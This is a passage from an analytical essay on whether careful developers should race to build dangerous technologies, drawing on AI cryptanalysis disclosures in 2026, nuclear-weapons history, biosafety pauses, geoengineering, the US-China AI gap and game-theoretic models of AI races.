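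The best-known argument against openness appeared soon after OpenAI was founded. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagines that the elites of 1920 foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one country will monopolize it. Their physicists then discover how to build a bomb without uranium, using parts from a Model T engine. Any mistake in assembling it sets off an explosion that destroys the hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and everyone is dead within a week.

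Alexander then describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes what she has learned, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches on the AI while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines when the AI is switched on.

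Alexander says this argument depends on AI going from modest to superhuman ability very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and on powerful AI being hard to control without long preparation. He agrees that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. As of 2026, the evidence is mixed. Open-weight models only months behind the best ones have been in public use without a catastrophe, which is some evidence against the most extreme version of his fear. But AI is now speeding up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that control is difficult.

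OpenAI's founders read the essay. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever summarized its argument to Musk and the others and concluded that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". So within a month of OpenAI's launch, the public case for the company differed somewhat from its founders' private expectations.

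Alexander is mainly worried about accidents, but similar reasoning applies to deliberate attacks. Suppose that a single holder of a dangerous system has a 1% chance of misusing it, and that nobody else could resist. Suppose instead that a thousand people hold it, each with a 0.1% chance of misusing it. If those chances are independent and there is no defence, the probability that at least one holder causes a disaster is about 63%. If the other holders can use their own systems to stop 99.9% of attacks, the probability falls to about 0.1%, and spreading the system makes everyone safer. With these invented numbers, the two policies are equally dangerous when defenders stop about 99% of attacks. Altman and Alexander could therefore agree about human nature and still disagree about openness, because they differ on how well defenders would stop attacks.

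### Holes in the internet's encryption

Cryptography gave the companies a real case in 2026. In July, Anthropic's post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use. The day after the post, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its old encryption and could test the new methods before adopting them.

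In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in encryption that people were using. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies had said that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

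Accounts differ on what the government did about this. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. The same people said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but is unsure whether every company complied. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed such reports on 8 December and denied that it was slowing AI.

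Altman supported the government, telling a podcast that encryption was "a huge national security issue" and something of a special case, and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when. If the reports are accurate, the government wanted the companies to do less in this case, whereas in the Pentagon dispute it wanted to do more with AI than the company would allow. Neither supporters nor opponents of state control can assume they know whether the state will be the cautious party or the reckless one.

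Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should withhold details of a dangerous weakness while others repair it. But people come to trust encryption when it survives attacks, and she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in this conclusion.

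The companies' own experience is good evidence for her view. If Anthropic and OpenAI could find weaknesses within months of each other, a third laboratory probably can too. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this area. The American government tried and failed to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

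Temporary secrecy can still be useful. Suppose defenders need twelve months to replace a weak method, and a hostile state would discover the weakness by itself in three. If the finders publish immediately, every capable attacker has up to twelve months to use it. If they keep quiet during the repairs, the hostile state has nine months and ordinary criminals may never get a chance. But if publication would frighten people into finishing the repairs in eight months, secrecy gives the hostile state a month more than publication would. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because the government hasn't said which methods are weak.

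*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, put out one short statement that named no algorithms. Cryptographers who knew more were, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Because so little was public, other experts tried to infer from official guidance which algorithms were affected, and rumours spread that a very common method was broken. He fears that people will now replace their systems in a panic, which costs more and can take important services down.

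He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Nobody without access to classified information can say. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that it is supposed to help repair. A right to see new findings first would give it time to warn the public or to exploit the weaknesses. This is the strongest reason to involve another institution in deciding how long findings stay secret.

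### Whether defenders can keep up

Encryption is one of the easier cases because a repair already exists. The new standards use different mathematics and don't share the old ones' weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. A short period of secrecy can therefore help defenders, though the case for secrecy weakens as they finish switching. Attackers may still have recorded old messages that they will be able to read later.

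Ordinary software flaws are harder, because there are so many of them and many organizations have to install each fix. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Giving hospitals the same tools as hackers helps only if the hospitals have staff who can use them. A laboratory might need months to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen, and getting it to everyone could take much longer, while an attacker needs to release the pathogen only once. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, handing out more copies doesn't create any defenders.

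Ball argues that the balance of power is wrong if any malicious person can easily harm millions, and also if individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom. He would keep collective restrictions narrow and reserve them for a small class of serious risks. That seems right, but somebody has to decide which model abilities pose those risks, and a developer usually learns what a model can do before anyone else.

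Giving everyone access to an ability makes people safer and prevents a monopoly if defenders who have it can prevent or repair damage faster than attackers who have it can cause it. Otherwise, a few people have to hold the ability for a time, and a government that takes it from a company needs outside limits on its use as much as the company did.

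## Was a worse builder really close behind?

People who build a dangerous technology, whether in a company or under a government, usually justify it by saying that somebody worse is about to build it. Outsiders can't look inside an AI developer's laboratory to check this claim, but they can check it for some older technologies, because wars ended, archives opened and scientists on the other side wrote memoirs. In each case we can ask whether there was a rival, how far behind it was, what the builders knew at the time, and whether they changed course when they learned more.

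### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write. It said uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and urged the government to secure a supply and support research. Its evidence about Germany was that the country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. That evidence was thin, but suspecting Germany was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, and Germany did start a uranium project that year.

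Germany was a rival, and *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* by the historian Wellerstein (2015) puts it in a similar position to the United States until 1942. American fear peaked that summer. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of what became the Manhattan Project, wrote in June that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and he assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew and had perhaps started sooner. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but notes that it was also self-serving, because Compton wanted more effort put into his own programme.

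At about the same time, the Germans decided not to give a bomb priority. They judged that it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They were wrong about the Americans, who in turn overestimated them and raced against a programme that hardly existed. When the war ended, German physicists were still trying to get a reactor working, a step that came well before a bomb. Enrico Fermi had done this in Chicago more than two years earlier, in December 1942.

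The Americans learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely but couldn't treat this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few congressmen that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

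The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, they captured documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later wrote that these gave "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and he and Groves waited until the following spring for confirmation.

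Groves had a serious reason for caution, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb could justify a great deal of work. But Wellerstein points out that if only occupying all of Germany could show there was no rival, the fear of one could justify almost anything until then.

### The one who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work on the bomb to deter Hitler, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British delegation. In a 1985 article quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb to threaten retaliation, and never imagining that they would use it first. He had doubts quite early, but *Joseph Rotblat: a man of conscience in the nuclear age* quotes him as saying that he stayed, unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

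In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Wellerstein, he was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left, though other factors may have contributed to his decision.

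In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why he thought the others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Some believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he says, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide. Rotblat was describing people he disagreed with, forty years later, so his account of how common each reason was deserves some caution. But these are ordinary reasons, and none of them depends on Germany, so they could keep a project going after its original justification had disappeared.

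Szilard, who had helped to start the project, also saw that the justification no longer held. In July 1945 he circulated a petition to President Truman, and 70 scientists signed it, most of them in Chicago. The signers wrote that they had worked to defend the United States against a German atomic attack, and that this danger had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender, and warned that otherwise America would bear responsibility for opening an era of devastation. A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory found that 83% preferred some kind of demonstration, though many of them accepted military use if that failed.

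Truman did not see Szilard's petition before the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Groves looked for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Many of the bomb's builders reconsidered when they learned more, but by then others were making the decision. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

### Teller was right about the Russians

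The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after America's first test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Yet nearly everyone in Washington was surprised, and some wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Adding more of the cheap fusion fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no upper limit.

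The physicist Edward Teller had pressed for the hydrogen bomb for years. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that America could only delay it by some years. In 1949 he and his allies argued that the Soviets would certainly succeed in time. If America held back, they said, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power, and at worst surrendering. They also thought that building this bomb was morally no different from building any other weapon.

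The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of government scientific advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended that the Atomic Energy Commission not develop the hydrogen bomb, though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six members wanted America to promise unconditionally never to build it, because a bomb of unlimited power "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two present, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

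Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer confirmed at his 1954 security hearing that the six had opposed the programme itself. People sometimes describe their advice as opposing only a crash programme.

The committee had also considered what would happen if the Soviets went ahead. It argued that an American programme wouldn't deter them, and that if they used such a weapon, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a weapon of the same kind. This reply to the careful-builder argument is unusual because it holds even if a worse builder succeeds.

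President Truman rejected the advice and announced a hydrogen bomb programme in January 1950. Oppenheimer changed his mind a year later, after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes the change largely to his belief that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb anyway.

The committee had thought it far from certain that the Soviets could produce the weapon within a decade, but they did it in six years. In November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, a device with a yield equivalent to ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet test of August 1953 released some fusion energy, but its yield was only a few hundred thousand tons. The Soviets were a determined rival, but they did not test a bomb with the same unlimited potential as Mike until November 1955, three years after the United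 States.

### How much would waiting have cost?

The physicist Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 largely to work on hydrogen bombs. Yet York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, argues that following the committee's advice against building them would have been safe even if the Soviets had ignored America's restraint.

York supposes that the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its atomic bombs. In August 1953 it detects the Soviet fusion test and starts a crash programme. If this programme takes about as long as the real one did, the United States tests its first hydrogen bomb around April 1956. York thinks that faster computers and several more years of theoretical work could have brought this forward to September 1955. He then considers two possible dates for the Soviets.

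| | First American hydrogen bomb of unlimited power | First Soviet one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. York says this wouldn't have mattered, because building a large number of weapons takes several years after a first test. America had also tested an atomic bomb in November 1952 with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, which was enough for the few targets that might need so large a bomb. In 1955 America had over 2,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

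York considers a later Soviet date more probable because Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. The evidence that the fallout helped them is poor. Andrei Sakharov, who did much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalls in his *Memoirs* (1990) that he and a colleague collected snow to look for traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Still, the Soviets knew about the explosion, so York could be right that it spurred them on.

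Sakharov turned down two offers of weapons work before the state assigned him to it in 1948 without asking, but his reasons for doing it resembled those of the Americans. He came to believe that the world would be safer if both sides had the weapon, and that his country had to be strong enough to prevent another war like the one it had just survived. He later campaigned against nuclear tests and won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he still wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the Soviet weapons program anyway.

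York thought there was a small chance that delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed to do without the weapon. If Sakharov's testimony about Stalin is right, that chance was very small. But York's main argument assumes that the Soviets *would* have gone ahead, so Sakharov doesn't refute it. Even if Teller was right that the Soviets would build the weapon, he could still have been wrong that America had to build it first.

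York's argument depends on America's large existing lead. If America had had twenty atomic bombs instead of hundreds, or if a single hydrogen bomb could have destroyed its ability to retaliate, a few months might have mattered a great deal. Whether his reasoning applies to AI depends on whether a company or country that came second could still defend itself.

### Scientists who held back

In 1957, however, Weizsäcker refused to work on nuclear weapons. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the army and played down how destructive they were. On 12 April, 18 leading nuclear scientists answered him in the Göttingen Manifesto. Weizsäcker, Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, signed it, along with others who had worked on uranium for the Nazi government. The 18 scientists explained that one tactical weapon could destroy a small city,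 and declared that none of them would help to make, test or deploy nuclear weapons of any kind.

The signatories didn't deny that there was a worse builder. The Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs, and they accepted that fear of these weapons was helping to keep the peace, though they didn't trust it to last. They argued that a small country would be safest without nuclear weapons. West Germany never built its own bomb, but the manifesto wasn't the only reason. Adenauer had already promised the Western allies in 1954 that the country wouldn't make nuclear weapons, and American ones protected it. The army later received missiles and aircraft that could carry American warheads. Refusing was much easier for scientists whose country had a powerful ally than it would have been for Sakharov.

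Influenza researchers paused work on making bird flu more transmissible for about a year. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The wild virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including both group leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They extended it until January 2013, when they said several governments had set out rules for doing the work safely.

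The rival in this case was mostly evolution. The researchers argued that the virus might acquire the same ability naturally, and that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for. Fouchier's virus needed as few as five, some of which already occurred in the wild, but nobody could say whether a natural virus would take two years or two hundred to acquire them all. The researchers gave up little by pausing. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, they knew one another, and most of them depended on public funders who were already worried. The two groups had also made the dangerous viruses before the pause began, and they published their methods during it.

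The researchers who warned about mirror life acted much earlier. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, along with most of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended against making one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

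Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had been working toward mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her own project after studying the risk. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and knew of no one close to doing it. They publicized the danger and asked funders not to pay for the work, rather than arguing that somebody would eventually do it and that careful people should do it first to develop defences. Anyone who wanted a biological weapon could learn from the warning where to look, but they were betting that ten years of open discussion was worth that risk.

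### A company that wants to dim the sun

Stardust Solutions makes something close to the careful-builder argument about solar geoengineering. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, and it had raised $75 million by September 2026, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It is developing silica particles, some combined with calcium carbonate, that aircraft would release into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight. Yanai Yedvab, its chief executive, estimates that releasing a million tons a year would cool the Earth by half a degree Celsius and cost about $10 billion annually.

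The best-studied alternative is sulphur, which volcanoes release and which can damage the ozone layer and cause acid rain. In Latitude Media's *Inside the most sophisticated plan for solar geoengineering*, Yedvab argues that many actors could afford to do geoengineering badly, and that someone is less likely to if a safer option exists. He says Stardust will never deploy its particles without the approval of several governments, and he hopes three or four other groups will develop their own options within a few years. This makes him less possessive than most of the AI builders, although his company is seeking patents.

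The argument holds only if somebody would otherwise use sulphur. One American start-up, Make Sunsets, already sends up weather balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits", but its balloons are far too small to affect the climate. The economist's worry is that one country, or even one billionaire, could afford to cool the planet alone. The Salata Institute's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (2025) reports the conclusion of Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith that only the United States and China could carry out a large programme over other countries' objections. The institute's later summary of research, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), likewise describes rogue players as unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

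If that is right, the reckless billionaire is a poor reason to hurry, and the two governments are a better one. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. But a government prepared to defy the rest of the world might not wait for Stardust's approvals, especially since Yedvab admits that sulphur could be a little cheaper. His particles would appeal more to a cautious government that refuses to spray sulphur, so a safer product might make geoengineering both less harmful and more likely. Yedvab calls a related objection, that the prospect of cheap cooling reduces the incentive to cut emissions, "a very valid concern".

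It also matters who decides that the product is safe. The company has published its own safety principles. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, describes them as an attempt to fill a gap where few rules exist. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* reports that Stardust wrote most of its scientific papers with university experts and is submitting them to journals. *Reading the Signals*, a critical essay on the company, argues that legitimacy "is not something one can author for oneself". Janos Pasztor, Stardust's former adviser on governance, told Undark (2025) that the company didn't yet have a "social license" and hadn't met all his requests for openness.

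Stardust is doing research and lobbying in Washington, and wants to be ready to deploy this decade. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, it has tested measuring equipment outdoors with ordinary white smoke but has no current plans for outdoor tests of its particles. In December 2026, one of its founders and three co-authors suggested using engineered particles to develop the measurements that governments would need before deciding anything (Kushnir et al., 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*).

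Harvard's experience gives Stardust's argument some support. Researchers there planned to release tiny quantities of particles and study how they behaved, but the university dropped the experiment in 2024 after years of controversy over governance and consent. Work in the field continued, and Stardust, a private company, is now one of its best-funded developers. However, Stardust existed before Harvard's decision, so it didn't take Harvard's place.

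### What six cases can support

"It is coming anyway" is a factual claim, and it was badly wrong about Germany after 1942 but roughly right about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A builder's fear can be sincere and still be poor evidence, as Compton's was, because he had only his own programme to judge by.

These six cases can't show how often the claim is true, because they are too few and nobody drew them at random. People remember the atomic bomb because the Manhattan Project succeeded. When scientists decide against a dangerous idea, they may leave no trace, so any list of famous cases probably has too many races and too few refusals. The successful refusals were also comparatively easy. Nobody stood to earn billions from mirror bacteria, and 39 flu researchers could agree on a pause by email. AI companies may not be able to stop as easily, though the Manhattan Project doesn't show that nobody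 ever stops.

The United States also helped to make the Soviet Union a real rival by racing Germany, which had dropped out. The Soviet project was small until Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, and Soviet spies had copied much of the American design. Historians cannot establish when the Soviets would have tested a bomb without the Manhattan Project.

### How far behind is China?

OpenAI's founders feared Google as a rival in 2015, and Google was certainly close. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a capable chatbot that it kept from the public, partly because it worried about harmful and false answers, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Altman had been right that Google could build such a thing, but the evidence that Google would have been more reckless with it is much weaker.

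Today's AI developers mostly mean China when they speak of a worse builder, and how far behind it is depends on what one measures. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, longer than the 90 days mentioned to Reuters. Amodei puts China several years behind in producing advanced chips.

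Both figures can be right. Knowledge of how to train a good model spreads quickly, and Chinese developers have gained some of it by copying American models' outputs. Chips spread more slowly, and a developer needs enormous numbers of them to run millions of AI workers or try thousands of research ideas at once. If AI progress comes to depend mainly on AI doing research, the chip gap should matter more than a comparison of published models suggests. Such comparisons also miss anything that companies on either side haven't released. So a builder arguing that there is no time for caution will cite the models, while one arguing that there is time, as Amodei does, will cite the chips.

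A country can be close behind without racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a race as a situation in which an actor makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before the others. By that definition, they doubted in mid-2025 that a race was under way.

The evidence about China is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim and promised to add to a planned investment of 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing. The government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of new devices and agents by 2027, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and public services. A government can promote adoption while letting companies pursue superintelligence,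 but that is different from making superintelligence a national project.

American officials and companies who see a race tend to emphasize what Chinese executives say, while sceptics emphasize what the Chinese state funds. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The Chinese government could quickly take over a company's programme, and it may have secret plans that its public ones don't mention. Stalin's response to Hiroshima suggests that China might change its priorities after a dramatic American success, even if it isn't racing now.

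What America should do can depend on the answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the ordinary case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with simple scores. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. But they argue that these scores leave out much of the danger of racing, including the danger to the winner. Suppose the added risk of catastrophe lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 2 to 1. With these invented numbers, racing is better than holding back only if the other side is more than 50% likely to race.

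Each side also affects the other's estimate of whether there is a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan for AI. A Chinese official who reads those documents has much better evidence that the United States is racing than Compton had that Germany was.

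## Does one more careful developer lower the total risk?

Even if a less careful developer is close behind, joining the race may not lower the total risk. A careful company entering the race changes the risk in three ways. It may win in place of a riskier rival, its example may make its rivals safer, and its presence may make everyone hurry. Hurrying raises the risk while the other two effects lower it, so a company can be much more careful than its competitors and still increase the total risk.

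### How much haste cancels the benefit?

Suppose somebody is certain to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one of the existing developers builds it first. A careful company then enters the race, with a 30% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. The total risk falls to 17%, because 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%.

Now let haste add *a* percentage points to the risk of every system, including the careful company's own, and let the company's example take *e* points off its rivals' risk. The total becomes:

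0.7(20 + *a* − *e*) + 0.3(10 + *a*) = 17 + *a* − 0.7*e*

Haste adds to the risk whoever wins, while the company's example reduces it only in the 70% of cases where a rival wins. Entry therefore raises the total risk above the original 20% when *a* exceeds 3 + 0.7*e*. If nobody copies the company, three points of added risk from haste cancel the benefit of its entry. If its example takes two points off its rivals' risk, the limit rises to 4.4 points.

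The limit moves a lot with the other inputs:

| Company's chance of winning | Risk from its own system | Haste that cancels the benefit, if nobody copies it | The same, if its example takes 2 points off rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10% | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 18% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The bottom row could describe a company that thinks its system carries a 10% risk when the true figure is 18%. The company is still safer than its rivals, but if its example doesn't make them more careful, even one percentage point of added risk from haste is enough for it to do harm.

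The total risk also depends on whose place the newcomer takes. Suppose the 20% is an average of two equally likely winners, one with a 12% risk and one with a 28% risk. If the newcomer takes all of its 30% chance from the riskier one, the total falls to 14.6%. If it takes it all from the safer one, the total is 19.4%, and almost any haste makes entry harmful. A company founded by a rival's most worried employees could easily displace the safer developer. Their departure might also make the rival less careful, in which case *e* would be negative.

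All of this assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the careful company finishes first and a rival still builds its own system with the same 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28% (treating the two risks as independent). In that case, the careful company has only added to the risk, unless it uses its lead to make the rival safer or stop it.

### Racing to the precipice

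These examples treat a company's carefulness as fixed, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this happens. It was written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

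A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is its enmity toward the rival. When *h* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *h* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so dropping precautions easily decides the race.

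Two teams that don't know either team's capability, even their own, are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *sh* to it, so its expected payoff rises by ε*sh*/μ. But its AI is also slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(2*h*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

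Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. With two teams, the results are:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | μ/2*h* | 1 − μ/2*h*, or zero once μ reaches 2*h* |
| Only their own, *x* | *x*/(1 + *h*) | 1 − 2μ/3(1 + *h*), or (1 + *h*)²/3μ² once μ reaches 1 + *h* |
| Everybody's, with a gap of Δ | Δ/*h* | 1 − μ/3*h*, or *h*/μ − *h*²/3μ² once μ reaches *h* |

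If μ is 2 and enmity between the teams is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is zero when they know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything. Information raises the risk here because a leader who learns that a rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, knowing more lowers the risk, from 56% if each team knows only its own capability to 42% if both know everything.

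Halving enmity when μ is 2 lowers the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five fully hostile teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 60% when no team knows any team's capability and about 67% in the other two cases. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

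Every team in this model would make the same choice in the same position, so adding a team shows only the effect of extra competition, not the effect of a more careful company or the example it might set. But the model exposes a weakness in the earlier example, which treated the company's 10% risk and 30% chance of winning as unrelated. If precautions slow a company down, one that insists on them must either win less often or be better at building AI than its rivals.

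### What later models changed

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, the leader can lose through bad luck, and a number *m* sets how decisive a lead is. A team with a half-point lead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% if *m* is 10.

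This largely reverses the warning about information. A race is safer when every team knows everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead nearly decides the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each side then bears the burden of precautions that protect both. A careful AI company is probably in such a race, since its rivals' systems would still exist if it finished first.

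Hostility matters in another way in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states. A moderately hostile laggard, or a weak one, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind may cut corners on safety. Helping such a laggard catch up can therefore make everybody safer, so a longer lead doesn't always reduce the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, they move resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of entrants, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they took part. An executive could therefore sincerely believe that the race is a bad bet for everyone and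 still join it.

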